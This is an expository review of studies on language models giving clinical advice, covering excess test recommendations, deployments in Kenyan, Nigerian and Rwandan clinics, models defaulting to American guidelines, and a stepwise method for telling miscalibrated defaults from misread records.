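Without a test, treating is better than waiting when the risk is above 33% if patients are sure to return, or above about 5% if they cannot. At a 20% risk, waiting is better only if more than about 89% of such patients would come back. A model that tests first by default would be right at the first clinic and wrong at the other two. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of two Nigerian clinics, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) note that treating without a test can be correct where no test is available or in a life-threatening emergency.

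### Extra tests and referrals

Language models seem to recommend more tests than doctors order. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), Dvir Aran and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 American outpatient and emergency visits and priced the resulting plans at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans. Extra tests and specialist referrals contributed about equally to the difference. Plans from systems built for medicine were no less expensive than those from general chatbots, and instructing the systems to be careful about cost reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of cases, and that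 the AI systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those.

Some of the extra care was justified. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included tests or other orders that guidelines support but the physician had left out. The AI systems had only the notes, while the physicians had seen their patients.

The doctors in this study were American, so the extra testing is not simply American practice carried abroad. It may come from guidelines and textbooks, which list the tests a condition could call for, or from the way developers score medical answers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) points out that listing every possible test has no downside for a language model, and that rubrics designed to check completeness penalise omissions more than extra tests or referrals. In the paper's study, nine primary care physicians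 wrote plans for 200 cases. The share that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians saw a model's advice, mainly because they added tests, treatments and referrals. Only 4% of the plans gained an inappropriate test or treatment, but the guidelines that defined "inappropriate" mainly reflect rich countries' health systems.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviews patients by text and draws up plans, with patients at a real primary care clinic. Physicians' plans scored better than AMIE's on practicality (P = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (P = 0.004). *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) had used simulated consultations and found no significant difference in how often AMIE's and physicians' plans avoided inappropriate investigations. AMIE's plans avoided them 79% of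 the time at the second visit and 83% at the third, compared with 83% and 86% for physicians' plans.

The same tendency can affect the choice of treatment. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b asked for PET-CT scans for multiple cancer patients and never recommended palliative treatment, suggesting further examinations instead. Many hospitals in poorer countries have no PET-CT scanner, so their patients would have to travel far for the scan or go without it.

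### Three studies in one Kenyan clinic network

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its record software. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to get a language model's comments on a visit.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's management advice fitted local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%). The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%) and invented content in 50 (3.4%), most often a wrongly expanded acronym or drug name.

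Foreign guidelines cannot explain most of that harm. The advice departed from local guidelines in only 14 records, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful recommendations were in records where the advice was consistent with them. Even if every record with invented content also contained a harmful recommendation, at least 51 harmful cases would have involved neither invented content nor a departure from local guidelines. Some of these may have been lapses of judgment, the most common kind of failure in the English medication reviews described earlier.

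Clinicians did not reliably filter out the harmful recommendations, 67 of which appeared in the final notes. However, in 118 records, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their original notes.

The 99% figure has two weaknesses as evidence about the model's own defaults. Penda had introduced a rule-based reminder system in 2019–2020, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The language model was therefore often commenting on plans that already followed the guidelines. Guideline alignment is also a loose check on thresholds, because a guideline can permit a test that a particular patient can't afford.

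Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, as in the later review, the chance of a sample that size containing no harmful cases would be only about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards, although the tool or the way clinicians used it may also have changed between the reviews.

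In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician. Penda adapted the tool through its prompt, which contains information about the clinics, a summary of relevant guidelines, and examples of what should trigger each colour.

Testing showed that the model's default alert threshold did not suit Penda's clinics, because it produced too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories. The details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked. The team corrected this without retraining the model by choosing a more lenient threshold, and kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

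Korom and colleagues then compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about seven fewer affected visits per hundred. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters could judge only what clinicians had written down, so better notes may account for some of the improvement. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study.

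*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, run between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The prompt was again designed to keep GPT-4o's advice in line with Kenyan national guidelines. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

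Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no significant benefit. It had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

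The prescribing results suggest that the clinicians' habits mattered more than the model's defaults. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics when the clinician had the tool and 79% when the clinician did not. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that treating fever with antibiotics may be deeply ingrained, though they note that the fever group was small (315 patients).

Clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Reviewers rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts from the model as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 195 of the 1,000 in full and 573 in part. The reviewers considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

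The tool did not increase spending on medicines. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient after adjustment, and running the model cost $0.04 per patient. Reviewers also gave higher ratings to the treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But Penda's clinics are urban and private, with regular audits and a digital record system, so a rural public clinic might benefit more from the same advice or be less able to act on it.

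### On-site physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria

Reviewers who work from notes cannot know what the clinician missed or left out. Abaluck and colleagues addressed this problem at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, interviewed and examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each. They then revised the plan after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic saw the same patient independently, provided the care, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The team also offered malaria, urine and anaemia tests to patients with relevant symptoms.

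The team adapted the model through a prompt, which it refined in pilots to keep the comments short and avoid excessive laboratory testing. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians saw little improvement. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, while the share with a wrong or unnecessary medicine stayed at about 21%. The number of tests that physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, despite the prompt. (These ratings leave out the first 169 patients, because a software error had fixed the order in which physicians saw the two plans.)

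The effect on testing depended on the condition:

| Condition | Health worker alone | Health worker with model | Physician | Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of patients for whom each plan included the test. The model's advice reduced malaria testing, which was sensible in the dry season, when few patients had malaria. It increased urine and anaemia testing, which the health workers already used about twice as often as the physicians. Only one of the 15 added urine tests and one of the 27 added anaemia tests came back positive. Testing 27 patients chosen at random from the anaemia group would have found about three positives on average, so the model's advice did not seem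 to pick out the right patients.

The urine test cost the patient about 50 cents, and Abaluck and colleagues accept that one positive in 15 could justify that price. The extra tests might not have been worthwhile if we also count the patient's time or the antibiotic resistance that further treatment might cause.

Incomplete notes explain some of the disagreement over tests. The team reran the model with the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Test recommendations that moved the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The remaining conflicts could be due to the model's default threshold for testing or to gaps in the physician's own notes.

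Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed 59 of the cases on paper. They found errors in the revised plans less often than in the originals, by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians, who had seen them in person, found a difference of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The two groups seem to have differed mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's advice changed how health workers handled this condition, and the academics expected larger health benefits from the change than the on-site physicians did. The on-site physicians may have thought that the treatment would not work, or that it was not a priority for someone who had come about another problem.

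Both groups of physicians work in the same city, so they disagreed about the threshold for acting rather than about foreign and local medicine. Their disagreement is also some reason to discount the improvements that reviewers found in the Kenyan written notes.

### Local questions in Rwanda

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort into making their test local to Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, they asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Rwandan general practitioners and nurses answered the 5,609 usable questions, as did five language models. Expert raters then scored the answers to 506 questions on 11 criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers added one of these criteria, understanding of the local context, after consulting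 local stakeholders.

All five models outscored the local clinicians on every criterion, including local context. Gemini 2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Four models scored only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

The scores probably overstated the models' performance. The raters seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for avoiding omissions. A rater who values completeness may also give high marks to a list of tests that a village health worker cannot order. Each exchange was a single question and answer, and no patient's care depended on the result.

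### Are imported defaults the main problem?

The Kenyan safety review makes it unlikely that imported defaults cause most of a model's mistakes in a poorer country. Recommending tests too readily is more likely to be a lasting problem, since it persisted in Nigeria despite a prompt written to prevent it. But the models also recommended more tests than American doctors did, so this default is not simply a rich country's practice.

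The African studies do not show how the same models would behave without local instructions, because neither team tested this on the same patients. Penda's staff built AI Consult for their own clinics, and the Nigerian team refined its prompt through extensive pilots. Some of the good guideline alignment in Kenya may therefore be due to the work of Penda's staff rather than the model's own defaults.

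## Which country's guidelines language models follow

Without local instructions like those in the Kenyan and Nigerian prompts, a model has to default to some country's medical practice. To find out which, researchers have given models cases in which two countries' guidelines conflict. Nearly all the countries in these tests are rich, so differences in equipment and staffing matter less than they did in Nairobi or Kano.

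### Why national guidelines differ

Guideline committees in different countries read many of the same trials but often have good reasons to recommend different treatments. For antibiotics, the main reason is resistance. In *Different recommendations for empiric first-choice antibiotic treatment of uncomplicated urinary tract infections*, Haslund, Dinesen and colleagues (2013) compared the drugs that six European countries recommend first and stressed the need to avoid those with high rates of resistance. Denmark's first choice for a lower urinary tract infection is pivmecillinam. According to *Diagnosis and Antibiotic Treatment of Urinary Tract Infections in Danish General Practice*, 83% of treated patients without a penicillin allergy received it.

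Guidelines also differ because of drug approval and cost. For example, a Chinese guideline could recommend icotinib for lung cancer but an American one could not, because the drug was not approved in the United States. A health service that pays for everyone's medicines may refuse an expensive drug with a small benefit, even if private insurers elsewhere would cover it.

Committees can also weigh the same evidence differently. For strep throat, the American guideline recommends ten days of penicillin or amoxicillin, the British one allows five to ten days of penicillin, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends five days for low-risk patients and ten for high-risk ones. *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections*, a review that compares these guidelines, notes that five days may be enough to cure the symptoms, while ten days clears the bacteria from the throat more often.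 The right length therefore depends partly on which outcome a committee cares about more. The American committee rated the evidence for its recommendation as high quality, while the British committee rated the evidence for its own as low or very low.

Some differences between national guidelines are probably just convention. Denmark, Norway and Sweden all treat adult ear infections with the same penicillin for five days, but the doses differ. *Antibiotic treatment recommendations for acute respiratory tract infections in Scandinavian general practices* lists 660 mg four times a day in Denmark, 1,000 mg four times a day in Norway, and 1,600 to 2,000 mg three times a day in Sweden. A Swedish patient takes roughly twice as much per day as a Danish one.

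When a question does not make clear which of these recommendations applies, a language model tends to follow the one from the country that supplied most of its training text and raters. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, collect some evidence that this favors the United States. About 93% of the training text of an earlier GPT model was in English, and American sources dominate the English-language medical literature. In 77 lung cancer guidelines from various countries, 30.6% of the citations were to American research, and no other country's share reached 15%. Bazerbachi and colleagues also argue that many of the people who rate models' answers judge them by American rules.

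### The same patient in two countries

The largest test of which country's guidelines language models follow comes from Google. Bergamaschi and colleagues used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients. They took 82 topics on which its US edition differs from its International edition, which combines American guidelines with British, European, Australasian and other ones.

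A Gemini model compared the two articles on each topic and listed differences that would change what a doctor does, such as a different first-line drug, a lower maximum dose or a different threshold for treatment. It ignored differences in names, spelling and units, so paracetamol and acetaminophen counted as the same drug. It then checked each difference against both articles and kept only the clear and clinically important ones. For each of these, it invented a patient whose treatment would depend on the difference, and placed the patient once in the United States and once in another country, such as the United Kingdom. This produced 731 pairs of cases, or about nine per topic.

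One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. The US edition recommends a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows NICE, which writes England's national guidance, and recommends routinely offering a statin only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. A doctor should therefore start her on a statin in Chicago but hold off in London.

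Seven Gemini models each wrote five plans for every version of every patient. The prompt always named the country. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the seven, graded each plan against that country's recommendation on a four-point scale, and only plans with the top grade counted as adherent.

All seven models did better on the US versions, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. The team then repeated the test with web search, and again with the full article from the matching edition in the prompt. These are the average adherence rates, with the first two rows worked out from the reported changes:

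| What the model received | US version | International version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and country | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| The same, with web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The same, with the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

Without help, the models sometimes used a country's medical terms without following its clinical criteria. They wrote about NHS pathways, transfer by 999 ambulance and Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid that American doctors would call by another name), but applied diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. The models had clearly identified the patient's location, so the problem was a miscalibrated default rather than a reading error. It is also hard to spot, because a British doctor who sees the right local terms has less reason to question the criteria.

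Web search raised adherence on the international versions by 4.2 points but barely changed it on the US ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the models' training already covers US guidance well, so a search adds little. They also point out that a search for non-US guidance may return US or outdated pages.

The matching edition helped much more, adding 18.9 points on the international versions. But it also added about 13 points on the US versions, so only about six points of the gain were specific to the international cases. The models hadn't learned or didn't apply many detailed recommendations from either edition, and giving them the text helped.

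Every model did worse with the wrong edition than with no article, on both the US and the international versions. The prompt still named the patient's country, but the models tended to follow the text they were given. A British hospital that loaded an American reference into its system could therefore get worse advice than if it had loaded nothing.

The share of international failures that comes from an American default is harder to estimate. The models failed on 42% of the international versions and 31% of the US versions, a gap equal to about a quarter of the international failures. The true share could be larger, because a habit of giving the American answer also raises the score on US cases. Counting the failed international plans that matched the American recommendation would measure the share more directly.

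Some of the failures may also come from outdated knowledge. A model that gives the British advice from before a recent guideline change fails the regional test, just as it would by giving the American advice. In a companion test, the team wrote 630 US cases on which the US edition had recently changed its advice. The seven models averaged 70.9% without the updated article, about the same as on the US half of the regional test, and 15 points higher with it.

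The study has other weaknesses. Both editions come from one publisher. Gemini models did almost everything, from comparing the articles to writing the cases and grading the answers, and specialists did not audit the cases individually. The grader had agreed with physicians on 89% of 200 plans for ordinary cases, but nobody checked it against physicians on the regional cases. If the grader was biased towards American practice, it might have marked down some correct international plans, although it had the right recommendation to compare them with.

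### Conflicting guidelines in neuroradiology

Bazerbachi and colleagues tested models from three countries on choosing brain and spine scans rather than medicines. Two neuroradiologists in Lille looked for situations in which an American professional society disagreed with a French, British, Canadian or pan-European one about whether to scan, which scan to use, or when or how to do it. In acute stroke, for example, American protocols start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, while French ones favour early MRI. The team wrote 30 fictional cases based on these conflicts and, in March and April 2025, gave them to OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

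When the prompt named neither a country nor a guideline, each of the three models followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. When the team translated everything into French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26 cases. Guessing that the user works in the United States may be sensible for a question in English, but it is harder to defend for one in French.

The team then told the models which guideline to use. This should have removed any doubt about the country, but it was rarely enough when the guideline was not American:

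| Guidelines followed, out of 30 | OpenAI o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, named in the prompt | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Non-American, named in the prompt | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-American, named, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Non-American, named, with full text | 27 | 24 | 26 |

Prompting a model with only a guideline's name tests whether it can recall the guideline as well as whether it will follow it. A model whose training data included very little of a French society's recommendations can't follow them from the name alone, and these models answered anyway without indicating that they lacked the information. When given the text, they followed it in 80% to 90% of cases, so a preference for American practice that persists despite instructions can explain only a small part of the failures.

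MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model from January 2026 trained specially for medicine, did no better. It chose the American option in 19 of the 30 cases and the other option in none. When the prompt named a non-American guideline, the model followed that guideline once. Its small size probably explains much of this, since DeepSeek R1 has more than 150 times as many parameters, but MedGemma's fine-tuning data came mainly from American sources.

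These figures do not show how often a model would give a French doctor the wrong advice in practice, because the test was designed to include only situations in which guidelines conflict, in a field with many such conflicts. The models also date from early 2025, or late 2024 for Mistral Large. But the Google models are much newer and still had a gap when the prompt stated the country, so the problem has not gone away.

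### Antibiotic advice for four countries

In an older study of prescribing itself, *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) gave 24 short cases, mostly common infections, to six language models and to one general practitioner (GP) each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway. Antibiotics were appropriate in 12 of the cases. The prompts were all in English and named the country, except for the American baseline, which named none. The team compared each answer with the national guideline. They ran the models in August 2024 (the paper gives 2025, but the journal received it in November 2024), so the results are mainly of historical interest.

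All six models were good at deciding whether a patient needed an antibiotic, with at least 83% correct in every country. Their results were much less even on the details. These are averages across the six models:

| Country | Right antibiotic | Right dose and duration | Correct guideline cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85% | 40% | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 31% | 60% |
| Ireland | 83% | 18% | 20% |
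| Norway | 56% | 6% | 8% |

The models' choice of drug stayed fairly accurate outside the United States because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, countries tend to use similar antibiotics for the same infection. Doses and durations vary more. Scandinavian doctors treat ear infections with penicillin, so a model could name the right drug for a Norwegian patient and still fail by giving the Swedish dose. Across all six models, only 4 of 72 Norwegian answers had the right dose and duration.

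The GPs chose the guideline's antibiotic in 58% to 92% of cases and its dose and duration in 50% to 75%, so the Norwegian result for drug choice looks less bad beside theirs. All four GPs could cite the correct national guideline every time. Still, one GP per country is a very small comparison group, and each case that needed an antibiotic changes a GP's score by eight percentage points.

Norway's place at the bottom of the table may not be due only to its guideline being in Norwegian. Ireland's guideline is in English and freely available online, yet the models rarely cited it correctly or matched its doses. Ireland may be too small a country to appear much in the training text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception to the American advantage, getting the dose and duration right in 92% of the British cases and only 50% of the American ones.

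Marino's *Comparing large language models for antibiotic prescribing in different clinical scenarios* reports that OpenAI's o1 gave the correct dose in 97% of its answers, although no model in the comparison got the duration right more than 75% of the time. Local advice has remained difficult, however. According to EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise*, a general-purpose model prompted for locally relevant antibiotic advice was fully correct 46% of the time, well below a system built on local guidelines.

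### Training text, raters or the language of the question

The best evidence about training text comes from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models identify and follow guidelines. The researchers collected 3,418 guidelines, mostly from nine countries and regions, and turned 32,155 of their recommendations into conversations between a doctor and a patient. Eight models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations in these conversations but named the source guideline for only 4% to 30%. When the models had to continue a conversation from the point where a recommendation applied, they followed it 22% to 63% of the time.

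Such a model resembles the pooled model trained without hospital labels, because medical web pages often give a treatment without naming the country whose guidelines recommend it. A model trained on these pages may have learned both the five-day and the ten-day course for strep throat, but only a weak link between each course and its country. That would explain why stating the country helps less than supplying the guideline's text.

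Most models were best at naming sources when the guideline came from the United Kingdom, the United States or the WHO. GPT-5 usually did best, but the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 beat it on guidelines from mainland China. This fits the idea that the mix of training text matters, though the developers may also have tuned their models on Chinese guidelines. But if models can identify British guidelines about as well as American ones, as these results suggest, a shortage of British text can't fully explain why they apply American thresholds to British patients.

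There is much less evidence about the effect of raters. None of these studies varied who rated the answers or compared a model before and after it was trained on ratings. The French and Chinese models in the neuroradiology test leaned towards American guidelines as much as the OpenAI model did, so the raters at any single company are unlikely to be the cause. But the three companies could have hired similar raters, or trained on text written by other companies' models. Running the same 30 conflicts on one model before and after training on ratings would be a fairly easy way to test whether that training contributes to the lean.

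The language of the question can greatly change a model's advice. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 every time, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones. In the other runs it mostly recommended a doctor's appointment.

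Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and then applies that country's norms. In support of this, adding a location to the English prompt lowered the emergency-room rate to 7% for Tokyo and to zero for Mumbai. But language must also have some other effect, because when the prompt stated that the patient was in the United States, the rate was 40% in English, 47% in Japanese and 97% in Chinese. Perhaps the model treats a Chinese speaker in America as a traveller or a recent immigrant without a regular doctor, though the experiment did not test this.

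This result comes from one patient and one model, and it concerns where to send the patient rather than what to prescribe. It also seems to conflict with the neuroradiology test, where switching to French changed very little. One possible reason is that choosing between a clinic and an emergency room requires only a rough idea of how a country's health system works, while choosing the scan that a French society recommends requires knowing the recommendation.

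A question's language would be a poor indicator of which country's guideline applies, even if models used it consistently. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. They also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States about whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Anthropologists preferred answers adapted to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided.

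### Following a guideline and helping the patient

Nearly all of these studies measured whether a model followed a guideline or gave consistent answers, and none tracked what happened to patients. Suppose a statin would cut the risk of heart disease or stroke by a quarter for the woman with diabetes. Doctors would have to treat about 89 women like her for ten years to prevent one case, compared with 40 people at the British threshold of 10%. A model that prescribes the statin in London fails the test, but she might be slightly better off, depending on side effects and how much she minds taking a tablet every day, though the health service might reasonably prefer to spend the money on someone else.

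A departure from the local guideline is more serious when the guideline avoids a drug because local bacteria resist it, since the patient may then take a full course of an antibiotic that does not work. An adherence score can penalize a model equally for this and for a less serious departure. Grading rubrics can also reflect one country's norms. Bui and colleagues describe a rubric that gave lower scores to advice suited to women in India.

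Doctors often depart from their national guidelines too. An audit cited by Bazerbachi and colleagues found that between 58% and 86% of CT referrals in seven European countries followed the guidelines. In the Danish paper's comparison of urinary infections, only 22% of Belgian patients received their country's first-choice antibiotic, compared with 87% in Sweden. Some of the other Belgian prescriptions were probably right for the patient, but 22% of Belgian patients received quinolones, a class of antibiotics that doctors used in 1% of cases in Denmark and 3% in Sweden. A model that gave Belgian doctors the Danish or Swedish default might be wrong about the Belgian guideline but still improve on what many of them prescribe.

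## Telling a wrong default from a misread record

The researchers who tested models on conflicting guidelines made up the patient cases, so they knew which fact or threshold each recommendation should depend on. A doctor who gets one odd recommendation about a real patient doesn't have that knowledge, and can't tell at a glance whether the model misread the record or applied a miscalibrated default.

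### A three-step test

A tester can usually find the cause of a wrong recommendation by changing the model's input one piece at a time. For example, a tester could do this if an NHS trust's new model recommended co-amoxiclav and gentamicin for severe sepsis, against the trust's own guideline.

First, the tester has the model restate the facts that bear on the choice (here weight, kidney function, allergies and current medicines) and compares them with the record. The model should also list what the record leaves out, because an invented normal kidney test is as dangerous as a missed abnormal one. The comparison has to use the original record, because if the hospital's software gives the model a summary, the restatement may match a wrong summary. If the tester finds a mistake, they correct it in the input and run the case again. If the recommendation is now right, the misreading caused the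 error.

Next, the tester leaves the record unchanged and adds information about the site, such as its guideline, its formulary or a list of the tests it can run. If the model switches to the trust's regimen, that suggests its first answer was a default. Similarly, accepting icotinib as a substitute for gefitinib settled many of Watson's disagreements with doctors in Beijing. But a switch could also mean that the model never learned a detailed recommendation for this kind of patient. Supplying the matching reference article improved the Gemini models' answers even for American patients, where they had no foreign default to overcome. Checking whether the first answer would have been right somewhere else helps distinguish the two explanations. Co-amoxiclav plus gentamicin is the guideline regimen at 18 trusts, so in this case the model probably carried over another hospital's practice.

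Finally, the tester keeps the site information and changes one clinical fact that should change the answer. For example, if the tester adds a severe penicillin allergy to the record, the model should switch to the regimen the trust's guideline recommends for allergic patients. If it does not, it may be copying the first regimen on the page.

This last step is needed because a restatement is weak evidence of what produced a recommendation. A model can ignore an allergy when it chooses a drug and still list that allergy correctly when someone asks about allergies. Asking first can also change the recommendation, since the restated allergy becomes part of the text the model works from. It is better to get the recommendation first and ask for the restatement in a separate session. The same caution applies to facts about the site, as with the Gemini models that used British vocabulary while applying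 American thresholds.

Someone who knows the site should write down the right answer to each version before the model runs, or almost any change will look like an improvement. These are the main patterns:

| Restated facts | After adding site information | After changing one clinical fact | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the record | Recommendation becomes right | Changes as it should | Miscalibrated default, or a local rule that the model never learned |
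| Contain a mistake, and correcting it is enough | Step not needed | Changes as it should | Reading error |
| Contain a mistake, and correcting it is not enough | Recommendation becomes right | Changes as it should | Both |
| Match the record | Any result | Does not change | The model restated the fact but did not use it |
| Match the record | Recommendation stays wrong | Changes as it should | Misread guideline, poor judgment, or a mistake in the expected answer |

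### Why one run is not enough

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a change that has no effect can appear to fix an error. Suppose a model recommends the wrong drug in 60% of runs, whether or not it has the local guideline. If the tester runs the case once without the guideline and once with it, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the first answer will be wrong and the second right. With ten runs of each version, a fall from six wrong answers to one or none would be much better evidence that the guideline helped. A model that was still wrong 60% of the time would produce so few wrong answers in only about one of every 600 sets of ten runs.

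This much variation is realistic. For their NHS medication reviews, Normand and colleagues ran the same model ten times on each patient and automatically scored every answer from 0 to 1. The scores were nearly the same across all ten runs for only 27 of 190 patients. When the model's first run found nothing that needed action, another run had a 37% chance of finding something that did.

The team also ran the third step on a large scale, changing a fact that should rarely matter. They made three copies of each patient's record, identical except for one line giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. These scores suggest that the change had little effect on average accuracy, but some individual recommendations could still have improved while others got worse.

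### What the NHS reviews found

Normand and colleagues studied real patients in more detail than almost anyone else in this field, so their results are a good place to look for both kinds of error. They started with the records of 2.1 million adults and picked 300, deliberately including many with complicated or risky prescriptions. After they dropped 23 for poor data, 277 remained. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to list each patient's medication problems with evidence from the record and propose a specific action. It had no access to drug references or guidelines. An expert clinician then marked its work in three stages:

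| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients with a problem that needed action | 206 |
| The model flagged the patient | 206 (100%) |
| It also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| It also proposed a fully correct action | 71 |
| Patients with no such problem | 71 |
| The model correctly left the patient alone | 59 |

The model was fully correct for 130 patients (71 + 59), or 46.9%. Among the patients who needed something done, it was fully correct for only 34%. Its 100% sensitivity means that it flagged every patient who had a problem, which is much easier than working out what to do about the problem.

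The team found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist who manages it |
| Guidelines not fitted to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstood UK practice | 30 | Calling two ramipril prescriptions a duplicate |
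| Factual errors | 25 | Mistaking a heart drug for an opioid |
| Unsafe sequence | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

A clinician judged that about 92% of these mistakes would cause mild harm or none if someone followed the advice without checking it. One could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death.

The team attributed 25 of the 178 errors to wrong medical knowledge and the other 153 (86%) to failures of contextual reasoning. They concluded that larger knowledge bases and better retrieval would not solve the main problem.

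### The ramipril case

It can be hard to tell whether a wrong default or a misread record caused an error, as with the woman who was meant to take 3.75 mg of ramipril as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model advised stopping the smaller tablet as a duplicate, which would have cut her dose by a third.

Her case would pass the first step, because the model cited both entries with the right doses. The team had already told the model in the prompt that the patient was in the UK, and that duplicate prescriptions are common good practice when no single product supplies the dose. The model made the mistake anyway. Doctors outside Britain also combine tablet strengths to reach a dose, so the model was probably not following another country's default.

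The model may have lacked information about which tablets exist. Another patient took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril, a similar drug, to make up 6 mg. The model recommended replacing them with one 6 mg tablet, which does not exist. A better second step would therefore add a list of the strengths that British pharmacies stock. If the model then answered correctly, the cause would be missing product information; if it still called the prescriptions a duplicate, the cause would be a failure to apply the information it was given.

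For the third step, a tester could change the smaller entry from 1.25 mg to 2.5 mg. Two 2.5 mg entries are more suspicious, because the same total dose comes as a single 5 mg product. A model that gave the same answer for both versions of the record would probably be reacting to the repeated drug name and ignoring the doses.

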